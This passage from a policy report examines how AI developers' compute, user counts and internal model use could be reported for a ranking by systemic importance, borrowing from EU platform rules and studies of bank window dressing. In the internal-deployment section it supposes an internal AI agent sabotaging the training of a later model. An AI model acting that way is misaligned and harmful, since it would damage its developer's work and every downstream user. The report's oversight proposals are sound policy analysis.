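Under that rule, the invented model's total stays at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, but the run takes 30 days instead of 60 at the same utilisation. A developer that entered 30 days and the 16-bit peak speed would report half the true amount. The template should therefore include a field for the precision next to the peak speed.

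### How much error to allow

The European Commission lets developers estimate their compute by any method, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It expects them to document their assumptions. It chose the 30% margin partly because developers may have to estimate the total before training ends.

That margin is too loose for a ranking by share. Suppose four developers each used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so each should score 2,500 basis points. If one reports 1.8 × 10^25 and the others report 1.0 × 10^25, all within the margin, the first scores 3,750 and the others 2,083.

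An error that every developer makes in the same proportion does much less harm. If all four reported 20% too little, the sample total would also be 20% too low and every score would still be right. A ranking therefore depends more on developers using the same method than on the method being perfect. An annual return would also cover work already finished, so a compiler could reasonably set a narrower margin than the Commission's.

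### From models to a yearly company total

Reporting all research and training compute for a year would avoid many disputes about individual models. A developer would count failed runs, synthetic data generation and the training of a larger model once each, in the year the computing took place. It would not need to decide which product each experiment had helped.

The template would have to report each year's compute separately, which the European Commission's model files do not do. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model's life, so a model's figure is cumulative. If the invented model reached 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and received another 4 × 10^24 in 2027, its file would show 2.9 × 10^25 at the end of 2027, but only 4 × 10^24 would belong in that year's total. A developer would split a run that continued past 31 December according to when the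 computation took place.

One drawback of a company total is that a developer that wastes compute on poor experiments would score higher than an efficient one with equally useful products. Research compute also shows little about how many people depend on a developer, which is a good reason to keep it separate from inference compute.

### Rented, shared and hosted chips

Renting creates the most obvious risk of double counting. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

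Suppose company X owns 600,000 chips and rents half of them to company Y, which rents another 900,000 elsewhere. If X reports what it owns and Y reports what it rents, their figures add up to 1.8 million, although only 1.5 million chips exist. X appears to have 33% of the total, but it uses only 20%. A simple formula fixes this:

**capacity used = capacity owned + capacity rented from others − capacity rented to others**

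Companies would need to apply terms such as "rented to others" carefully. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, but Epoch AI notes that this half includes compute used to run Gemini models for business customers. Subtracting all of it as rented would exclude part of Google's own inference.

The compute that cloud providers use to host developers' models is hard to measure and attribute. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought including it might raise OpenAI's total by as much as 50%, though about 25% was more likely. Cloud providers could report hosted inference on a separate line, which would capture this compute without adding it to the developer's own capacity.

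Joint projects need a rule for dividing compute among the partners. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the model's provider, though the consortium itself may be. That gives the regulator one company to contact, but crediting the coordinator with all the compute would overstate its size in a ranking. If three partners directed 50%, 30% and 20% of a 10^25 FLOP run, each could report its own share, and the coordinator could also report the full figure once for the model.

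A company that modifies someone else's model should likewise report only the compute it adds. The Commission generally treats that company as the provider of the modified model if the added training compute exceeds a third of the original's. For an original trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 6 × 10^24. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that added 4 × 10^24 FLOP to this model would therefore count as a provider only if it could not determine or estimate the original figure.

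The template must specify the reporting date and whether capacity means the year-end figure or the yearly average. Epoch AI's publications page reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If capacity grew steadily at those rates, year-end capacity would be 85% above the year's average for Anthropic and 65% above it for OpenAI. Using year-end figures instead of averages would raise Anthropic's measured capacity relative to OpenAI's by about 12%. Asking for both figures would show the difference.

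### What outsiders can estimate

For individual models, outside estimates are often only good enough to show the rough scale. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the 90% range is a factor of 3 in either direction for a "confident" entry in its database, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. Applied to the invented model's 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, these ranges are:

| Label | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
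| Confident | 6.0 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 5.8 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative, because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. When even those details are missing, Epoch AI can estimate compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the other model's score. A developer with unusually efficient methods would therefore appear to have used more compute than it did.

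Capacity estimates have less uncertainty, but the choice of measure can matter as much as the estimation error. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74% as much capacity as OpenAI in gigawatts and 68% as much in H100 equivalents. Its reported spending on cloud compute during the year was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the low spending figure, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

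An H100 equivalent is a convention. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100s and Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53. This lets analysts add up different types of chips, but chips with the same peak speed may not do the same amount of useful work.

A developer's share of compute also depends on whether the total counts chips sold or chips running. Companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation took one quarter and 12 million if it took two. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million would be 8.7% of the chips sold, but 10.9% or 14.5% of those running. Developers know which of their own chips are running, so a reporting template that includes operating capacity could remove this uncertainty. A supervisor could compare the reported figures with chip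 and cloud records.

### Illustrative compute fields

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed collecting some of these figures in national registers. Developers would enter each frontier model's training, retraining and post-training compute, along with general information about the hardware, and would confirm or update the entries twice a year. The registers would cover models one at a time, so they would not give company totals.

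The fields below are an illustration written for this report and do not come from any existing or proposed template.

| Field | Unit | Period | Scope | Reporting firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training compute by model | FLOP | Cumulative to 31 December, with the year's addition shown separately | The European Commission's inclusions and exclusions | Developer, or coordinator of a joint project |
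| 2. Research and training compute | FLOP | Calendar year | All training, experiments, failed runs, evaluations and synthetic data | Firm that directed the work |
| 3. Inference for outside users | FLOP | Calendar year | Models run on capacity the developer controls | Developer |
| 4. Inference for internal use | FLOP | Calendar year | Staff and AI agents, except work already in field 2 | Developer |
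| 5. Hosted inference | FLOP | Calendar year | Another firm's model run on capacity the host controls, listed by developer | Cloud provider |
| 6. Capacity owned | H100 equivalents | 31 December and yearly average | Installed and operating chips | Owner |
| 7. Capacity rented from others | H100 equivalents | 31 December and yearly average | Operating chips, listed by supplier | Firm renting the chips |
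| 8. Capacity rented to others | H100 equivalents | 31 December and yearly average | Operating chips, listed by customer | Owner |

Fields 2 to 5 do not overlap, so a compiler could add them to find how much compute a company used to develop and run its models in a year. Field 1 overlaps with field 2 and would serve only as a breakdown. For capacity, the compiler would add fields 6 and 7 and subtract field 8. The compiler would need returns from large cloud providers as well as developers, even though a provider that trained no frontier models would receive no score.

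## Counting deployment and users

The compute fields would show how much work a developer's models do, but not who would have no alternative if the models stopped working, which matters more for a ranking by systemic importance. User figures are harder to define than compute because they have no common unit like the FLOP. A "user" may be a person, an account, a company or a program, and Annex XIII of the EU AI Act mentions registered users without defining them.

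### Nine possible measures

The working definitions in this table are illustrations and do not come from any rule.

| Measure | Working definition | What it indicates about dependence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly active users | People who send at least one request in a week | How many people use the service habitually | Occasional users, and how much each person relies on it |
| Monthly active users | People who send at least one request in a month | How many people the service reaches | The difference between one question and daily work |
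| Paying accounts | Paid subscriptions on a given date | How many people value the service enough to pay | Everyone on the free version |
| Business customers | Organisations that paid for access during the year | How many organisations would have to adapt | Their size and what they use the model for |
| Tokens processed | Text that models read and write in a year | Volume of work | How much the work matters |
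| Agent-hours | Hours that AI agents work without human steering | Work that would stop even though no person was using the service | Differences in speed between agents |
| Products built on the model | Other companies' products that used the model during the year | Indirect reach | How many people use each product |
| Use in critical sectors | Customers or revenue in finance, health, energy and so on | Where a stoppage could do most harm | Use that arrives through resellers |
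| Internal deployment | The developer's use of its own models | How far the developer's own work relies on them | Outside dependence |

Counting weekly rather than monthly users can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60 million people use developer A's chatbot every week and another 140 million use it on one day a month. Developer B has 150 million users, all of whom use its chatbot every week. In an average week, B leads by 150 million users to about 93 million, but A leads on monthly users by 200 million to 150 million. The weekly figure seems the better guide to dependence, since someone who opens a chatbot once a month could probably manage without it. The monthly figure is already used in EU law, which is a practical advantage.

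Counting only paying accounts gives a much smaller number than counting all users. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, or roughly one subscriber for every 18 weekly users. The subscriber count would leave out a student who relied on the free version every day.

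Token counts capture heavy use that user counts miss, but they also rise when a model uses more tokens per answer. If one model answers a question in 500 tokens and another uses 5,000 to reach the same answer, the second developer reports ten times as much use. Token counts also rise and fall with inference compute, so a ranking that scored both would count the same activity twice.

Counting agent-hours would measure automated work. A company that runs a thousand agents around the clock for 30 days uses 720,000 agent-hours, although it is one customer and may have only a handful of human users. But if the developer makes its agents twice as fast, the same work takes half as many hours and the developer appears less important.

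EU financial regulation offers a partial precedent for measuring deployment in critical sectors. A technology supplier that a supervisor designates as critical to finance pays an annual fee based partly on its turnover from services to financial firms, according to GRIP's *DORA critical third-party oversight fee calculation rules published*. The supplier must therefore be able to separate that turnover from the rest. Turnover would still understate the importance of a cheap service that a bank could not operate without. A developer also may not know that a software company has resold its model to hospitals.

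None of these measures shows how easily a customer could switch. A firm that has already connected a second developer's model might switch in an afternoon, while one that has built its software around a single model might need months. Developers cannot see most of their customers' backup plans, so whoever compiles the ranking would have to survey large customers.

### What companies announce

OpenAI usually gives weekly figures for ChatGPT, and Google gives monthly ones for its Gemini app. Sacra reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly active users on 2 November 2026. In July, Google reported 950 million monthly active users for the Gemini app (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026).

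Taken at face value, these figures give ChatGPT 56% of the two products' total. But anyone active in a given week is also active in the month that contains it, so ChatGPT must have at least as many monthly users as weekly users. If it had 1.5 billion monthly users, its share would be 61%. The statements are also more than three months apart. ChatGPT probably has more users, but nobody could calculate a reliable share from these numbers.

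Each company also changes the terms it uses in its own counts. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI announced that its models reached "more than one billion active users" and more than two million businesses, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. That sentence gave no time period and referred to OpenAI's models, not only to ChatGPT. OpenAI's August 2025 count of weekly users combined free, paid, business and education accounts, according to Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700M weekly users, over 4x from last year*, so adding business users to it would have counted them twice.

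Google reported weekly users for Antigravity, its coding tool, which had more than 1.5 million soon after launch (Google's *Q4 earnings call*). For Gemini Enterprise, its product for businesses, Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave 40% quarterly growth in paid monthly users but not the number of users. The same call reported 350 million paid subscriptions, but YouTube and the Google One plan accounted for much of the growth, so this is not a count of AI customers. Google also announced that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, a list of large US companies, use Gemini Enterprise. That is fewer than a hundred customers, and the statistic does not distinguish company-wide use from a trial in one department.

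Counts of developers who build on a model have similar problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that four million developers "have built" with OpenAI, according to WeRSM's *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users*. Read literally, that figure includes anyone who made one test program years ago and never came back.

The most comparable usage figures are token counts. Altman said OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, processed more than six billion tokens a minute. Google's comparable figure for the third quarter of 2025 was seven billion. Both figures exclude the companies' own chat apps, and each company divides text into tokens differently. The comparison also depends on the date, because Google's figure had reached about 22 billion by July 2026.

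### What the Digital Services Act counts

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required online platforms and search engines to publish their number of monthly active recipients (users) in the EU at least once every six months, averaged over the previous six months (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). A service that reaches 45 million recipients, about 10% of the EU's population, faces stricter duties once the European Commission designates it as very large, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits.

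A company cannot avoid designation by not reporting, because the Commission may use any other information it has. The Commission can also ask fast-growing services for more frequent figures, an approach that would suit AI developers. It ends a designation only after the service has stayed below the threshold for a full year.

The definition of an active recipient is loose. Someone who sees information on a platform counts, even if they don't click, buy or register. On a search engine, a person must submit a query and see results to count. Companies should count each person only once, "where possible", even if that person uses several devices or apps. They may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking.

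Privacy rules limit how accurate these counts can be. Simmons & Simmons' *EU Digital Services Act* explains that the Commission's guidance neither requires nor permits companies to track people to remove duplicates. A person who uses a chatbot with an account at work and without one at home may therefore be counted twice.

Companies also report with very different precision. In the first round, YouTube declared 401.7 million recipients while Spotify declared only "less than 45 million", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation*. The Commission complained that some platforms had published only estimates. Some companies still give only an upper limit. SAP's *Monthly Active Recipients According to the DSA* gives an exact 221,338 for one of the software company's services, whereas the photo site Pexels (2026) states only that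 it had fewer than 45 million in the first half of 2026. Such an upper limit shows that a service is below the threshold, but a compiler cannot add it to other counts.

### Disputes over the count

Zalando, an online fashion shop, challenged its designation in court. It sells its own goods alongside those of other merchants, and only the merchants' part is a platform under the DSA. Zalando estimated from the merchants' share of sales that this part had an audience of around 30 million. The Commission used the whole site's audience, more than 83 million. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not separate the people who had seen other merchants' listings from those who had not (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025).

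An AI template could use the same default. A company that adds a model to a popular search engine or office program would have to count everyone who used the product unless it could identify which of them had used the model. That would overstate some companies' reach at first, but it would give them a reason to measure it properly.

Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the court reasoned such overstatement does little harm when the count is only used to decide whether a service has passed a legal threshold. The court also accepted that the minimum visit for counting someone as active could range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. These differences would distort every score in a ranking by share.

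This problem has already arisen under the DSA, which requires very large services to pay the Commission a supervisory fee in proportion to their number of recipients. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, which the Commission had calculated using estimates from outside companies. The General Court allowed such estimates but annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should first have set out its counting method in a delegated act. It gave the Commission a year to do so and kept the fees in place in the meantime.

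Zalando and the Commission have both appealed the rulings they lost. *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in August that smaller and hybrid services were still unsure whether they would cross the threshold because there was no clear method for counting users.

The Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on the power of the largest online companies, has a more detailed method. Its annex, reproduced by Prighter, requires companies to base their counts on signed-in users where such data exist, and to give a second figure that includes people who are not signed in. Companies must also explain how they counted and where the result might be too high or too low. They may leave out an abnormal month, but not a regular event such as an annual sale.

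The annex defines an active user of a virtual assistant as someone who engages with it at least once in the month, for example by asking it a question. An AI template could use that wording almost unchanged. The rule for business users is less suitable because it counts each business account as one user. A company with 40 accounts would count 40 times, while a larger company with one shared account would count once.

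### ChatGPT under the Act

Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. The designation is in force, but the stricter duties start only in January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

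The growth in OpenAI's reported figures shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated as a guide to size. ChatGPT search had 41.3 million monthly recipients in the EU in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous six months (Search Engine Land, 2025). A year later the figure was 159.1 million. It was 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, more than four times the threshold, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

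These figures cover only ChatGPT's online search features. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience. Someone who asks ChatGPT to rewrite a letter would not be counted if it did not search the web. The figure could also rise without any new users if OpenAI made ChatGPT search the web more often. OpenAI warns that the average should not be used for anything other than DSA compliance.

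A compiler also shouldn't add the published figures together, because some people surely use more than one service. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox a combined reach of 262.9 million. The number of different people could be anywhere from 159.1 million, if every Reddit and Roblox user also used ChatGPT search, to 262.9 million, if nobody used more than one service.

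### When two companies serve the same person

Overlap is harder to handle when one company's product contains another company's model. Suppose a developer has 300 million direct users. A partner builds the developer's model into its own product, which has 200 million users, and 80 million people use both. Counting only direct users gives the developer 300 million. Counting everyone its model reaches gives:

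**300 + 200 − 80 = 420 million**

If the partner also reports its 200 million users, the sample total is 620 million, although it represents only 420 million people. This double counting also lowers other developers' scores. A rival with 180 million users, added to the sample, would score 3,000 basis points if the total excluded the partner's figure, but 2,250 if it included it.

Both companies' figures are correct. About 200 million people would notice if the partner's product failed, and 420 million would notice if the model failed. Reach is the better measure for ranking developers because the partner's users depend on the model whether or not they know its name. The partner should therefore report its users on a separate line that names the developer, and the compiler should leave that line out of the sample total. If the partner also trains frontier models, users of those models would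 count towards its own score.

To find the overlap of 80 million, the two companies would have to match their users, which they cannot do without sharing personal data. From their separate totals, they know only that the developer's reach is between 300 million, if all the partner's users are also direct users, and 500 million, if none are. A survey could narrow the range, and the template should include fields for the estimate and the method behind it.

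Even with a perfect rule, the sample total would count some people more than once. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini should count for both OpenAI and Google, since losing either service would affect them. If a partner sends requests to several developers' models, its users should likewise count for each developer, although they depend less on any one developer if the partner can switch automatically.

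Download counts for open-weight models do not measure use, because one copy can serve millions of people while thousands of others go unused or are repeat downloads by automated systems.

### What user counts miss inside the developer

Suppose a developer with 300 million outside users has 5,000 employees, who run 100,000 agents to write code, test models and plan experiments. Counting the employees as users raises the total by less than 0.002%, and the agents are left out because they are not people. Yet if one of the agents sabotaged the training of a later model, the damage could reach every outside user.

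*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what developers should report about their internal use of models. It defines an internally deployed model as one that carries out "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure. Earlier papers had limited the term to models that only the developer could use. The new definition seems more useful because a public model can do just as much damage inside the company as an unreleased one.

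Their proposed disclosures fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how the models relate to public ones, how they score on a few relevant tests, and what share of internal inference they account for.
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards are in place, how the developer has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour.
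- **Governance:** which uses are forbidden, roughly how many employees have access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

Developers would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner. They could publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. California's law already requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and these disclosures could make those summaries more specific.

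The most relevant item for a ranking is the share of internal inference, which Charnock and colleagues would let developers measure in FLOP, chip time or tokens. The choice of unit can change the result substantially. For example, if an unreleased model handles 20% of a developer's internal tokens and has five times as many active parameters as the public model that handles the rest, its share is 20% in tokens but about 56% in FLOP.

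The item is also ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues explain it as a comparison between internally deployed models and public ones, but under their definition a model can be both. A developer that used only its public model for research could therefore report either 100% or zero.

A share would not reveal the amount either. Eighty percent of a small laboratory's internal inference may be far less than 20% of OpenAI's. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active internal deployments but gave it a lower priority. Only one of the four disclosures they would request first is a number, the proportion of training changes that humans review. Their proposal aims to help outsiders judge whether internal use is safe, and a ranking would also need totals.

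### Illustrative deployment and user fields

The fields below continue the numbering of the compute fields and, like them, are an illustration written for this report. Scoring all of them would be unwise because most measure overlapping activity. Fields 9, 11 and 17 seem the best ones to score in a first ranking, and the others could start as unscored items, like those on the banks' form.

| Field | Unit | Period | Scope | Reporting firm |
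|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Direct monthly users | People | Average of the year's 12 months, and December | Anyone who sent at least one request through the developer's own products, with signed-out users estimated separately | Developer |
| 10. Direct weekly users | People | Average week of the year, and last full week of December | As in field 9 | Developer |
| 11. Users through partners | People | As in field 9 | Listed by partner, with estimated overlap with field 9 and between partners | Developer and partners |
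| 12. Paying accounts | Subscriptions and employee seats, separately | 31 December | Plans sold mainly for AI, with wider bundles listed separately | Developer |
| 13. Business customers | Organisations | Calendar year | Each corporate group counted once, in common spending bands | Developer and cloud providers |
| 14. Tokens processed | Tokens read and written, separately | Calendar year | Outside use, with chat apps and API listed separately | Whichever firm runs the model |
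| 15. Agent-hours | Hours | Calendar year | Time working without human steering, excluding time spent waiting, with outside and internal use listed separately | Developer and cloud providers |
| 16. Active products | Products | Calendar year | Other firms' products that used the model in at least three months | Developer and cloud providers |
| 17. Critical-sector use | Customers and revenue | Calendar year | A fixed list of sectors, with known resale listed separately | Developer and cloud providers |
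| 18. Internal deployment | FLOP, staff with access, and average number of agents running | Each quarter | Privileged tasks, with released and unreleased models listed separately | Developer |

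## False or flattering figures and how to check them

A developer could fill in every field of a template and still mislead whoever compiled the ranking. Some figures are wrong because of carelessness, vague instructions or lying. Window dressing aims to produce figures that are accurate on the reporting date but unrepresentative of the rest of the year. Researchers have studied this practice closely in banks, where checking whether the figures were true would have missed nearly all of it.

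### Four causes of a misleading figure

Suppose a developer normally runs 1,000,000 H100 equivalents and must report its operating capacity on 31 December. It could go wrong in four ways.

| Cause | What happens | Reported capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An employee counts a data centre with 200,000 chips twice | 1,200,000 |
| Differing interpretation | The company includes 150,000 chips that it has installed but not switched on | 1,150,000 |
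| Window dressing | The company gives up 300,000 rented chips from 28 December to 6 January | 700,000 |
| False reporting | The company runs all its chips throughout but leaves 300,000 off the form | 700,000 |

Window dressing and false reporting produce the same number here, but an inspector who counted the chips on 31 December would catch only the false report, because the window-dressed figure would be correct on that date.

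A second reviewer will find many honest errors, and clearer instructions reduce differences of interpretation. To counter false reporting, an authority needs records from outside the company and the power to punish. These measures do little against window dressing because the company has followed the instructions and told the truth, so the authority has to change what it measures.

### What banks do at year-end

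Ten of the indicators in a G-SIB score are balances on the last day of a bank's financial year. Together they carry nearly 87% of the weight (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021, *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*).

The bucket boundaries give a bank a reason to shrink those balances for a few days. For example, a hypothetical bank might be heading for a score of 231, just inside bucket 2, and hold over-the-counter derivatives with a face value of €40 trillion. Cutting them by 10% before the reporting date would lower its final score by about 3.5 points, based on the end-2024 sample total, and put it in bucket 1. With risk-weighted assets of €1 trillion, it would then need €5 billion less capital, and it could rebuild the derivatives in January.

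Garcia and colleagues looked for such dips in supervisory data on 166 large EU banks from late 2014 to early 2020. Official scores are calculated only once a year, so they built approximate quarterly scores by matching the ten indicators to items that banks report every quarter. They then compared each year-end with the quarters around it.

Scores fell at year-end by about 5 basis points on average across the whole sample and by nearly 20 for G-SIBs. Some G-SIBs' scores fell by more than 70, most of the width of a bucket. Without the dips, three banks would have joined the G-SIB list and ten would have been in a higher bucket in at least one year. The researchers estimate that these 13 banks avoided more than €31 billion in capital. Several of the banks dropped into a lower bucket repeatedly, which suggests that the dips were not accidental.

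The estimate is uncertain because the researchers had no quarterly data for banks outside the EU, whose figures are part of every score's denominator. They therefore tried several assumptions about how those banks behaved. Even if window dressing was widespread outside the EU, several EU G-SIBs still shrank enough to change bucket. The estimate is also likely to understate window dressing, because banks trim their balance sheets at the end of ordinary quarters too, so the figures used for comparison were probably too low.

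### Testing the seasonal explanation

A bank's figures may dip in December for reasons other than managing its score. Kotomin and Winters (2006), discussed by Garcia and colleagues, argued that customers prefer to hold cash at year-end, which shrinks banks' balance sheets. Bank levies and contributions to resolution funds can also depend on year-end figures, so a bank might be lowering its figures to reduce those charges.

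Researchers have mostly tested for window dressing by asking which banks cut the most at year-end. Berry and colleagues, in a 2021 study cited by Garcia and colleagues, found that US G-SIBs cut their derivatives at year-end more than other US banks did, and that these cuts had grown since the G-SIB rules came in. This is consistent with window dressing but doesn't prove it, because G-SIBs differ from smaller banks in many ways and may do more of their business in markets that slow down over the holidays.

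Comparing G-SIBs with one another is more telling. Garcia and colleagues found that those with less room above their capital requirements cut more. Some G-SIBs had a domestic surcharge at least as high as the global one, so a lower G-SIB score would not have reduced their capital requirements. These banks behaved much like banks that were not G-SIBs.

The most thorough test comes from Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a working paper that the Basel Committee published. They used confidential quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022. These banks held more than 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives by face value. For each bank, the researchers compared the fourth quarter (Q4) with the third quarter before it (Q3) and the first quarter after it (Q1):

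**window dressing = [(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] ÷ [0.5 × (Q3 + Q1)] × 100**

If a bank's derivatives fall from 100 to 90 and then return to 100, the measure is 20, twice the size of the dip.

The researchers then used difference-in-differences, comparing banks that expected to land close to a bucket boundary with banks that expected to be far from one, before and after the capital surcharges began to take effect in 2016.

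| Banks | Average year-end dip before 2016 | Average dip from 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a boundary | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| Far from a boundary | 4% | 6% | 2 points |

Holidays and customers' demand for cash affect both groups, so the 2-point rise among the distant banks serves as an estimate of the change common to all banks. Subtracting it from 8 leaves 6 points that the researchers can attribute to the surcharge. This works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the surcharge. Naylor and colleagues found that the groups had behaved similarly before 2016, after allowing for size, business model, capital and headquarters location.

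In the real data, the G-SIB rules accounted for about half of the year-end contraction in derivatives. That was about €30 trillion in face value, or around 5% of global activity, though the money at risk is far smaller. The derivatives indicator makes up only 6.67% of the score. The other half of the contraction had other causes, so the seasonal explanation still holds in part.

Banks that expected to be just below a boundary made the sharpest cuts. Banks just above a boundary made smaller cuts, perhaps because they expected supervisors to use their judgement to move them back up if they fell below it. The researchers found a link in the same direction for repos (short-term loans secured on securities) but call it less robust. Data for the euro-area banks start only in 2014, so their "before" period is short.

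Naylor and colleagues describe better evidence on repos, from a 2023 study of daily transactions by Bassi and colleagues. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs near a boundary cut the repos that counted towards their scores but kept up those that did not. Customers' holiday habits are unlikely to explain that difference. But the study covered only six G-SIBs, three near a boundary and three farther away, so chance differences between them could explain some of the result.

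### Averages instead of a single day

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report average values over the year instead of year-end values (Basel Committee, 2024). According to *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"* (Lambert, 2024), the Committee favoured daily averages for every indicator that measures a balance, but also asked for views on month-end and quarter-end averages.

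The choice of frequency matters a good deal. The table shows how far a reported balance would fall if a bank cut it by 10% around reporting dates. The daily row assumes the cut lasts five of 250 business days.

| Method | Cut at year-end only | Cut at every reporting date |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 10% | 10% |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 2.5% | 10% |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 0.8% | 10% |
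| Daily average | 0.2% | 10%, but the bank really is smaller all year |

Averaging quarter-end figures would leave much of the problem unsolved, because banks window dress at quarter-ends too. EU banks' repo volumes fall by around 12.5% just before an ordinary quarter-end and by 25% before year-end, according to research reviewed by Naylor and colleagues. An average of the four quarter-end figures would therefore still be almost 16% too low.

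There is some evidence that averaging works. Naylor and colleagues cite research on the leverage ratio, a separate measure of a bank's capital against its total exposures. EU banks could calculate it from quarter-end positions, while some other countries required daily averages. The EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks in those countries. Garcia and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Allen and Saunders, which found that US regulators' greater use of quarterly averages undid much of the window dressing of capital ratios.

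Banks objected to both the evidence and the burden. Three industry associations disputed that the Committee had robust evidence of window dressing, according to ISDA's *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024). They presented their comments as a way to get better data over the year. In the full response, *GFMA IIF ISDA Response BCBS G SIB window dressing consultation*, they also asked the Committee to set a common minimum standard and asked countries not to set their own averaging rules until the Committee had finished.

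The objection to the evidence has some force for repos, but much less for derivatives after the work of Naylor and colleagues. Even where it holds, a supervisor can justify averaging without accusing any bank of manipulating its figures, because a ranking is supposed to measure a bank's normal importance, and a December balance that is unusually low for seasonal reasons also measures it badly.

The reporting burden is a more serious difficulty. Daily averages of ten balances require a bank to produce about 2,500 values a year instead of ten. A bank probably knows its derivatives total every evening, but it compiles the statistics for its cross-border claims quarterly, and its Level 3 assets have no market price. The Committee offered to consider exceptions for items that are especially hard to average. Lambert reported that it also asked whether to apply the change to fewer banks.

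The terms described above are from the proposal. The Basel Committee's final amendments of October 2026 may differ in how often figures are averaged and in the exceptions.

### Which AI figures could move in the same way

No systemic ranking of AI developers exists yet, so there can be no direct evidence of developers window dressing for one. The argument in this part is based on how the figures work, and the examples are invented.

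| Figure | How a developer could move it without lying | What this would cost | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly inference compute | Stopping all service for a day removes about 0.3% | A day's business | The yearly total already does |
| Yearly training compute | Delay a run until January | A later model | Averaging over two or three years |
| Capacity on 31 December | Let leases lapse for a few days, or switch on a new cluster in January | Lost or idle chips | A daily average |
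| Monthly or weekly users | Limit free access, or run a promotion, around the count | Lost users or marketing money | A twelve-month average and a fixed definition of "active" |
| Notices for large models | Stop a run just below the threshold, or divide the work between affiliates | A weaker model, or some inconvenience | Yearly totals for the whole company |

Yearly compute is a flow, like payments, so a developer can't shrink it by cutting back on a single day, though its timing is a little easier to manage. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP a year for research and training and plans to start a 60-day run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 December. Waiting until 1 January would take about 9% off the year's total. But the postponed compute would appear in the next year's return, and a month's delay to a new model is expensive in this industry. Few companies would accept one unless they were very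 close to a boundary.

Capacity is easier to understate at year-end. In the earlier example, giving up 300,000 of 1,000,000 chips for ten days cut the year-end figure by 30%, but it would cut the daily average for the year by only 0.8%. This is probably harder for a developer than for a bank, because a bank can let some short-term contracts expire, while a developer with fewer chips has to slow down its products or research. The supplier would also need another customer for those ten days, or the developer would have to pay for chips it was not using.

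Fast growth can hide a 10% dip that would stand out at a mature bank. A developer whose capacity quadruples in a year grows by about 12% a month. If it cut its capacity by 10% at the end of December, the month-end figures would still show growth of about 1%, which would look like a slow month rather than a cut.

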